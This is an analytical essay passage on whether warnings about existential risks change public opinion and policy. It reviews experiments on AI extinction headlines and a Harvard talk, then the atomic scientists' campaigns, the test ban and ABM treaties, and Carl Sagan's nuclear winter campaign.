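Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. A comparison group saw no headlines, and the other participants read five headlines with short introductions. Some of them saw only stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some saw stories about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others saw stories about benefits.

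The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the stories would also reduce concern about present harms, as critics of extinction warnings often claim. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction stories thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this result.

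People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. This is good evidence that a few headlines do not displace people's other worries. But ministers and journalists have limited time, and talk of extinction could still take up their attention without changing what the public worries about.

A longer and more personal appeal shifted answers by about the same share of the scale, but the study was much weaker. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, took part in a discussion that included counterarguments, and answered questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction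 or a similarly permanent loss of human control rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their estimate. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This would fit with warnings mostly moving people who have not yet formed a view, but the groups are tiny. The study also had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The speaker was a co-author of the study, and people answered straight after hearing him, so some may have felt they ought to sound more worried.

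### From survey answers to political pressure

Even if a frightening message changes people's survey answers, it will put pressure on a government only if the change lasts, people care about the issue more than about competing ones, and they are willing to make some sacrifices.

Few experiments test whether the change lasts. In the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, researchers measured the outcome within a day in 194 samples and after more than two weeks in only 27. Average effects were no smaller in the later measurements, but these came from different experiments with different messages, so they don't show how the effect changed over time in any one group. Attention fades fast, as it did within days of DiCaprio's Oscar speech. Changes in opinion may last longer, but the researchers who ran the nuclear winter and AI experiments did not question the same people again later.

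People can call a risk a priority without ranking it above other problems. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But respondents did not have to say what should come lower on the list, and they could have given the same answer about many other dangers. Gallup's question about pollution was more demanding because people had to choose between national problems. At Harvard, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the statement about AI before the talk, so the rise to 96 percent is very weak evidence of how they would vote.

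People may also have opinions on a subject they rarely think about. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, only 30 percent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with their country's nuclear weapons policy. An issue that most voters know little about is unlikely to decide many votes, although familiarity is not the same as salience.

Finally, survey answers don't commit people to anything. The climate experiment asked people whether they supported higher carbon taxes, but those who said yes did not have to pay them. Tree planting took only a few minutes, yet none of the 11 approaches increased it. Asking people to accept higher taxes, slower growth or a weaker military position would be a much harder test.

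Public opinion may still matter, since Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopted climate policies. However, participants in their own study already rated their support for climate policy at an average of 72 out of 100, and the researchers conclude that governments may need to act from the top down. If support is already that high, another two or three points will probably not be decisive.

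A better reason is that a few people can change a great deal without moving the average much. One reader who goes on to found a campaign or run for office could matter more than a thousand whose answers shift slightly on a five-point scale, and experiments like these would not detect that reader.

### Years of repeated exposure

Real campaigns on existential risks last for years, while most of these experiments lasted minutes. The comparison groups had also heard the same warnings outside the experiments. Participants in the climate study had probably heard about the subject for much of their lives, and average belief was already 85.7 out of 100. The study therefore measured the effect of one more message, which can be small even if decades of warnings had a large effect.

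Repetition could strengthen belief, as in an availability cascade, or coincide with waning interest, as in Downs's issue-attention cycle. There is very little experimental evidence on repeated fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include three old studies, by Horowitz, by Kirscht and Haefner, and by Skilbeck and others, that varied how often people saw a message. All three found less favourable results with more exposures. In Horowitz's study, the effect fell from 0.37 after one exposure to 0.10 after several. But the groups had only 27 to 60 people each, and none of the studies came close to reproducing years of news coverage.

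The nuclear winter survey provides rare, indirect evidence over a longer period. In it, 5.4 percent of British respondents and 9.1 percent of Americans reported good knowledge of the subject from the debates of the 1980s, compared with 3.2 and 7.5 percent from recent media and culture. These are people's own recollections, and they don't show whether the earlier debate changed anyone's politics. They suggest that some people can remember an intense campaign for forty years, though fewer than one in ten respondents reported good knowledge from it.

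Participants in experiments also usually see a message without a rebuttal. In a real campaign, which may last several years, opponents reply, political parties take sides, and people who dislike a warning stop reading about it. Some predicted disasters also don't happen when predicted, which may make the next warning less believable. Researchers can test the effects of a rebuttal or a failed prediction separately, but only the history of actual campaigns can show how these effects combine.

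## What did the atomic scientists' appeals achieve?

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs were among the first to campaign against a danger to all of humanity, and some continued for decades. Wartime secrecy confined their earliest warnings to the government. After August 1945 they could also speak in public, so their record allows a rough comparison between private and public appeals, often by the same people.

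### Private warnings, 1944–45

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, how close the Americans were to having one. He expected the Soviet Union to build one too, and wanted the Western allies to talk to Stalin and offer openness in return for common security. Admirers got him meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt in the summer of 1944. According to von Hippel, Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill vetoed the idea and said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think Bohr had little effect on Roosevelt except to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

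That September the two leaders agreed in writing that the suggestion of telling the world "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Within days, Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to reveal its more secret side, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Bohr had taken his proposal to the two people who could act on it, and they probably distrusted him for making it.

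In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that without an international agreement an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. They thought other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. They proposed showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan.

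The government had more senior scientists to consult. Its advisory committee on the bomb asked four of them, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They replied that they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel objects that the committee never asked what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, the Chicago group's main concern.

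Leo Szilard, who had worked with Einstein on the 1939 letter, asked the new president, Harry Truman, not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed the request, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to the War Department until August, when an assistant filed it as secret. Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

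Almost no one read the petition, so its 70 signatures could have little influence. It might have failed even if more people had read it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but believed the military had decided well before then to use the bomb.

### Civilian control and world control

In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic energy after the war. It would have put all atomic research under a commission that military officers could help run, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer and other senior scientists supported it. Many of their younger colleagues feared that it would extend military secrecy to university physics, and were angry that the House committee had allowed only one day of hearings.

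Scientists at the four main project sites agreed to send colleagues to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to the science writer Daniel Garisto. They also gave interviews, speeches and classes on atomic science for members of Congress. Their new Federation of Atomic Scientists had a small office and one secretary, but it was allied with large organizations, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a national federation of trade unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

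The House committee held a second day of hearings. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun overhauling the bill. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that gave civilians control of atomic energy. Truman signed it the following August as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

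This is probably the scientists' clearest success. The decision followed their campaign and reversed the government's own position, and reporters noticed the pressure at the time. McMahon, an ambitious new senator looking for a subject, also influenced the decision, as did John Snyder, a Truman official who gave the president a critical analysis of the first bill. But Snyder argued that a good bill would rest on scientific expertise, so his advice was partly a product of the same campaign.

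The scientists did not get everything they wanted. News of Soviet spying in February 1946 strengthened the Army's supporters, and Congress added a military liaison committee and harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets. The president could also order the civilian commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly all the weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The campaign had helped put a civilian commission in charge of the nuclear programme, but the commission went on producing bombs.

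The scientists' slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!", but they made much less progress on world control than on the first two parts. They published *One World or None*, a book of essays, about half of them by Nobel laureates. Inkstick reports that four scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics about setting up a world government and received more than 100 replies. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure forced Truman to endorse international control in late 1945, before his Secretary of State had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The endorsement was symbolic, and Truman lost a bargaining point by making it.

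The scientists even had a detailed proposal ready, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer drafted most of this American plan for an international authority over atomic energy. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan to the United Nations and let him rewrite it. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's version, which would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States revealed nothing comparable.

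The same people campaigned for civilian control and international control of atomic energy in the same months, so fame and skill can't explain why only the first campaign succeeded. Civilian control required Congress to pass a bill that was already moving through it. The Army lost the most, and the United States did not have to give up any weapons. International control needed Stalin's consent, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets.

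American support for international control was weak too. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one. In October, 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported control through the UN Security Council. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, says scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on civilian control than on examining American plans for international control. More work on those plans might have produced a fairer one, but Stalin would still have had to agree to it.

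Von Hippel writes that the scientists' influence faded quickly as public interest fell and they returned to research and teaching, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. They also had active opponents. The federation had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, but declined after 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union and the FBI increased its surveillance of scientists who favoured arms control.

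### A manifesto and a clock

By the mid-1950s both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and scientists began to speak of human extinction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a manifesto warning that a war with such weapons "might possibly put an end to the human race". Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, helped him recruit eminent scientists to endorse it. Einstein endorsed it in his last public act before he died in 1955, and it became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

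The manifesto asked scientists from around the world to hold a conference, which they could do without a vote in any parliament. They first met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The public appeal by famous people thus led to the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately during the Cold War.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit Pugwash with vital background work for the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The value of that work is hard to judge because governments negotiated the treaties and had other advisers. Bronson was also running the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that came out of the same movement. Von Hippel reports that Eduard Shevardnadze, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, traced the Soviet government's "new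 thinking" on security to the manifesto's call to "learn to think in a new way". If so, the manifesto took thirty years to influence a government. However, Shevardnadze was a reformer and had reasons to claim Einstein as a predecessor.

The Bulletin also publishes the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew it for a 1947 cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. They stood at two minutes in 1953, after the hydrogen bomb tests, and at 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War.

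On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its reasons included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation, according to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The web page for the magazine's latest issue, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026), still shows that time. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

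Beard and Bronson call the Doomsday Clock perhaps the most widely recognised symbol of existential danger. That is good evidence that it gets attention, but it is hard to name a law, treaty or budget that followed from a change in its setting. The best-known changes came after nuclear tests and political events, so a match between the clock and world affairs would mostly show that the people who set it respond to events. The clock also comes with no single proposal for a government to adopt. It may keep nuclear war in people's minds between crises, but we can't check this against a Cold War without the clock.

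### Fallout and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing made a clearer request and concerned a more personal danger. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout in an unexpected direction. The government concealed the contamination of Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, but the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, came home with radiation sickness, and one man died. The accident did more than any scientist to cause the worldwide outcry that followed.

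Scientists warned people far from the test sites that they were in danger too. About half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly over the whole planet. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize three years earlier, and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures on a petition to end atmospheric testing. Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov each estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness.

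Other scientists, led by the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the harm from such low doses was negligible. The historian of physics Spencer Weart says researchers have still not settled the question. The argument was also partly about nuclear policy, since Pauling wanted to slow weapons development and Teller wanted stronger deterrence.

The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, which scientists and local volunteers began in 1958, directly measured children's exposure to nuclear fallout. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body, so children who drank contaminated milk stored some of it in their teeth and bones. Families eventually gave about 320,000 baby teeth, and researchers found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90 in them. The survey did not show that any child had become ill, but it showed parents that the danger had reached their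 own families, which few warnings about existential risks can do.

The survey's most quoted result is that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This result can't have helped to bring about the treaty, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. Only the early results, from 1961 onwards, came early enough to influence it. They showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s.

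The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that year for his part. But the treaty came six years after his petition, and in between the governments suspended testing and then resumed it. When Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. Later that year the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history.

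The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation for the timing of the test ban agreement. It brought the two governments close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to seek an agreement, which they reached within ten months. Weart also describes the negotiations as a sign of improving relations between the superpowers. The crisis does not explain why the agreement concerned testing rather than another subject, such as missile numbers, but years of public argument about fallout had already put a test ban on the agenda.

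Fallout and verification both help to explain why the treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Underground tests released much less radioactivity, so a treaty that allowed them still dealt with what most frightened the public. They were also harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The governments had discussed a complete ban for years, but the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than Khrushchev would allow. A ban on other tests needed no inspectors, because each side could detect violations from outside the other's borders. That the governments sought a complete ban first suggests that verification decided what they left out, while concern about fallout made a partial ban worth signing.

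Public concern probably also helped with ratification, which required two-thirds of the Senate. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with cancer and leukaemia. The speech shows what he expected to persuade voters, though not necessarily his own motives. Pauling and the tooth survey therefore very likely helped make a ban popular and may have hastened it, but they are much less likely to have caused it by themselves.

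The treaty was binding and the three signatories largely kept to it, which ended most of the global fallout. But the arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground, while France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. The campaign had persuaded people to think of nuclear weapons partly as a threat to children's health, and once the fallout declined, parents had less reason to keep up the pressure.

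### Missiles near American cities

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to build a defence against ballistic missiles, despite warnings from his science advisers that an enemy could easily defeat the system and that it would provoke a Soviet build-up. He was also facing Republican claims that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The Defense Department then decided to put the interceptors in the suburbs of major cities. Boston, Chicago and Seattle were among the first. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. People living near the planned sites feared an accidental explosion and protested. Most objected to the location, whereas the scientists thought the system would be useless or harmful anywhere.

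Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two senior government advisers, explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how decoys and other cheap countermeasures could confuse or blind the radars that guided the interceptors. Von Hippel says that the article made the issue accessible to members of Congress who had become interested because of the suburban protests. The scientists' technical argument could also outlast the protesters' dispute about sites.

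That mattered when President Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. This answered the residents' main complaint, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings anyway and invited the scientists to testify. Opinion in Congress moved against the system. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

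The scientists had lost the vote, but Nixon could see from the margin that he might not be able to build much more. According to von Hippel, Nixon's administration decided to bargain the system away. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, with a protocol of 1974, set a binding limit of one site with 100 interceptors for each superpower. The advisers' failure in 1967 is a useful comparison, because they made much the same technical argument before the public became involved. The comparison is imperfect, since a new president had taken office and the Vietnam War had made Congress more suspicious of the military.

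American protests also can't explain why the Soviet Union agreed. Its leaders were at first reluctant to limit defences. Soviet scientists had heard arguments like Garwin and Bethe's at Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who helped to organise that group, credited the treaty to these discussions in a report he drafted shortly before he died. He was describing his own work, but his readers at the Soviet Academy of Sciences would have known if the claim was absurd. The treaty came too late to prevent one result the critics had predicted. Both sides had already developed missiles with several warheads, partly to overcome the expected defences, and each was on its way to 10,000 long-range warheads.

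### Insiders or public movements?

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for these agreements. Lawrence Wittner, in his three-volume history *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), argues that public protest did more to restrain governments than the good sense of officials did. He draws heavily on government records in which officials worried privately about public opinion. They had little reason to pretend to one another that protesters mattered.

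Zaidi and Dafoe consider elite opinion "paramount" in the 1940s, but they also give examples of public pressure. Policymakers did not fully explore some alternatives to international control because these involved preventive war, which was unpopular. In 1948 an American policy paper on atomic warfare avoided the question of striking first so as not to upset the public. Public opinion affected the paper's wording but not necessarily the war plans, so a record of officials worrying about protest may show only that they chose their words carefully.

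The case for insiders is that somebody has to turn public alarm into terms that governments can accept. Voters who wanted an end to fallout could not work out how to detect a secret test, and suburban protesters had no influence over the Soviet leadership. Some people did both public campaigning and private diplomacy. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped lead the American campaign against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the test ban.

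Bohr, the Chicago scientists, Sakharov in 1961 and Johnson's advisers in 1967 all relied on private persuasion and failed. The campaign for international control was widely publicized and also failed. The three successes, civilian control, the test ban and the missile treaty, each had both public pressure and experts in contact with officials. This suggests that the two approaches work better together, but three cases are very few, and each success had other causes. Private advice that worked may also have left less of a record.

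Scientists also found it hard to advise governments and make public appeals at the same time. Nixon disbanded the president's science advisory committee after some of its members publicly opposed missile defence and other policies. The Soviet government removed Sakharov from his position as an insider when he published his objections to missile defence.

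## What did Carl Sagan's nuclear winter campaign achieve?

In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan used his fame to warn that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. Sagan taught at Cornell University, had won a Pulitzer Prize and had presented *Cosmos*, then the most-watched science series in television history. His campaign depended mostly on one celebrity scientist and one new finding, so its effects are somewhat easier to trace than those of the atomic scientists' movement, which had many leaders and lasted for decades. The US government has also since released many of its own papers on the subject.

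### From burning cities to failed harvests

The idea of nuclear winter grew out of research on dust. In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a global dust storm, and its instruments showed that the dust was warming the upper air and cooling the ground. Sagan and his colleagues James Pollack and Brian Toon then calculated how much volcanic dust would cool the Earth. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half and perhaps by more than 99 percent, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a history of the campaign (Powell 2023).

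Richard Turco, who had long studied the effects of nuclear weapons, joined Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan to calculate how the smoke would affect temperatures. *Nuclear winter* appeared in *Science* in December 1983. People usually call the paper TTAPS, after their surnames' initials.

In their account, explosions over cities start fires that give off soot. The team estimated the amount by multiplying the area set alight by the flammable material per unit of area, the share of that material that burns, and the share of the burned material that turns into smoke. An error in any of these numbers produces a proportional error in the estimate. The heat of the fires lifts the soot. Rain soon washes out much of what stays in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain there for years. Because soot is black, it absorbs sunlight, which warms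 the air around it and leaves the ground dark and cold. Crops fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

The team's main case was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of that aimed at cities and industry. Daylight fell to a few percent of normal. The paper gave land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons. In *Nuclear Winter*, his article for the general public, Sagan (1983) used the coldest of these temperatures for the main case and said the land would stay below freezing for months. He added that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species".

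In the team's simulations, a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals, produced almost as much cold as a much larger war if every bomb exploded over a city. This claimed threshold surprised even the team. *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 article in Reason, traces the result to the inputs. The small war had about 1,000 explosions over cities and the large one about 2,000, a much smaller difference than in megatons. The team also assumed twice as much flammable material in the small war. The low threshold therefore depended heavily on how much there is to burn in a city, which researchers still know poorly.

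In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could conceivably cause a climatic catastrophe. According to *Reason*, his limit was fewer than 1,000 warheads, when the two countries had more than 50,000. Sagan also argued that a surprise attack now made less sense, because smoke from the enemy's cities would reach the attacker even if the enemy never fired back.

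### *Parade* before *Science*

The campaign began months before the public heard of it. In April 1983 the team presented its findings to other scientists at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the organisers of a planned conference hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. The firm recruited artists to illustrate nuclear winter and helped set up a satellite link with scientists in Moscow. The firm's chairman later said the campaign cost $100,000.

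On 30 October *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, ran the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" on its cover. Estimates of its reach range from more than 10 million recipients (Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*) to 80 million readers (Powell). The conference opened in Washington the next day with 500 participants and 100 media representatives. American and Soviet scientists compared findings by satellite for 90 minutes. In November Sagan joined the televised discussion after the ABC film *The Day After*, where he compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000. *Science* published the paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the *Parade* issue.

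Sagan had several reasons not to wait. He thought nuclear war was the greatest threat facing humanity, and some officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration believed that a country could win or at least survive one. Three of the five authors worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the administration. When the director objected to the work, Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. Sagan's fame therefore helped to get the finding released at all, although his family friend David Grinspoon says Sagan was not a major contributor to the science.

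Sagan also expected publicity to help the finding prevent a war. In a second *Parade* article, in September 1984, he compared nuclear winter to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. On this view, private advice to the US government would not have been enough, because Soviet leaders also had to believe in the danger.

Critics thought Sagan had announced a political conclusion before other scientists could test it. Reason magazine called paid publicity before publication "destructive of the goals of honest inquiry". Some critics favoured arms control. One of them, George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the team had published prematurely and was deeply critical of its methods.

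The complaint about secrecy is only partly fair. A long draft had circulated among specialists since March, and Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results. He also admitted that the team might have left out something important. But ordinary readers could not judge how much the results depended on a very simple model, and most other scientists had to respond to a magazine article before they could read the paper. The early publicity also committed Sagan to figures that later models were likely to change.

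*Parade* gave its alarmed readers few ways to act. A box headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the magazine offered to deliver the letters. Sagan already had a proposal for much smaller arsenals, but he argued for it mainly in a journal for foreign policy specialists. Powell notes that even the second article, "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter", made recommendations only for governments and armed forces.

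Surveys don't show that the campaign made Americans feel closer to nuclear war. Powell finds that their sense that war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the *Parade* article came out. But this is only weak evidence that the campaign failed, because Sagan was arguing that a nuclear war would be worse than people thought, not that it was more likely. Without repeated polls on how bad people expected a war to be, it's impossible to tell how much he changed their minds.

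### The government's answer

Much of the government's scientific interest came before the publicity. In August 1983, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. They found that smoke could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental areas by as much as 30 °C. The article by Crutzen and Birks had prompted the study, according to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr 2024), a collection of declassified documents. The researchers also knew of the TTAPS draft and considered their results in "qualitative accord" with it.

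The Defense Department had asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate in early 1983. So the finding reached officials through expert channels, and they would almost certainly have studied it without the *Parade* article. Still, the finding came from outsiders, and the Defense Secretary's adviser on nuclear weapons said that his department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke.

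The campaign probably had more effect on Congress. Sagan testified there in 1984, as did Edward Teller, the physicist who had opposed Linus Pauling over fallout and now supported missile defence. Congress then put a binding clause in the defence authorisation act for 1985, but it only required the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report by 1 March on the climatic effects of nuclear war and evaluate what they meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence.

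Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a major nuclear war might cool the Northern Hemisphere and said that nobody could predict by how much. He had some good technical objections. The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to release heat and no coasts, and it spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the first moment. A newer analysis of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities had found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke from wildfires, depending on the month. (This did not test the smoke from cities, which mattered more to the theory.)

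On policy, Weinberger concluded that deterrence, the administration's arms control proposals and Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, were all "fundamentally sound". He used nuclear winter as a further argument for each. He argued that new weapons would start fewer fires because they were more accurate and less powerful, and that a freeze on new weapons would keep the dirtier old ones in service. A missile shield would destroy warheads before they could start fires. Weinberger thought that even a partial shield might do more to protect the atmosphere than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept.

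These arguments had some basis, since the amount of smoke depends on what burns and not directly on the number of bombs. But the administration had adopted all of these policies before it heard of nuclear winter. Senator William Cohen, who had asked for the evaluation, doubted that anyone could have done it in 17 pages. The president's science adviser, George Keyworth, found the report "mostly mush".

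Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued about the Pentagon's nuclear winter study before two House subcommittees on 14 March 1985. Sagan said that as a student paper it would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood. More seriously, he complained that the Pentagon had failed to examine the effects on food production and society. Perle said he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. He said the best protection against nuclear winter was a strong deterrent, and he rejected joint research with Soviet scientists because he thought they let politics taint their findings.

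Some defence analysts took the implications further than Weinberger did. In January 1985, Jeremiah Gertler of the RAND Corporation, which advises the US military, suggested that planners could avoid highly combustible cities and use smaller weapons. He also thought a president in a crisis would need an estimate of how each strike would rebound on the United States. That September, a report to the Pentagon found that American planners did not account for the smoke and dust their targets would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A serious effort to shrink the war plans began only in the late 1980s, and Burr does not attribute it to nuclear winter.

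The research budget is a more exact measure of the government's interest. The Defense Department's spending on the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Energy Department was spending about $2 million a year. An interagency committee considered a programme of $50 million over five years, but the agencies cut it to a few million dollars of new money and promised nothing beyond that. In 1986 Congress's auditors called nuclear winter a "plausible theory" with numerous uncertainties. Their frankness about the funding irritated the White House science office.

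### From winter to autumn

The first major outside review, by a National Academy of Sciences panel in December 1984, supported the campaign. The panel found a "clear possibility" that a 6,500-megaton war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone, though it stressed how uncertain the calculations were.

Three-dimensional simulations, which could include winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans, then predicted less cooling. In May 1985 Michael MacCracken of Livermore simulated the effects of 150 million tons of smoke and found sharp falls in temperature but no long deep freeze, partly because his simulated war began in summer, when the land was warm. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the effects would be more like a "nuclear fall" (autumn) than a nuclear winter. Thompson told CBS News that nothing in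 the new simulations made human extinction seem a real possibility.

A nuclear autumn could still cause a famine. Crops can fail at temperatures well above freezing, and a large international study published in 1985 described ruinous effects on agriculture. A US government committee that reviewed the study in 1988 concluded that the damage to food supplies might be even worse. The revisions therefore weakened Sagan's claims about −25 °C and extinction much more than his warning that most survivors would starve.

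*Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, maintained that changes to the many inputs had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. Other modellers thought the predictions had weakened more. MacCracken says in a Retro Report film that their global models never produced anything like Sagan's result, but that the climatic effects were real and important. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who led the Federation of American Scientists at the time, thinks much of the public ended up believing that the whole danger had been exaggerated.

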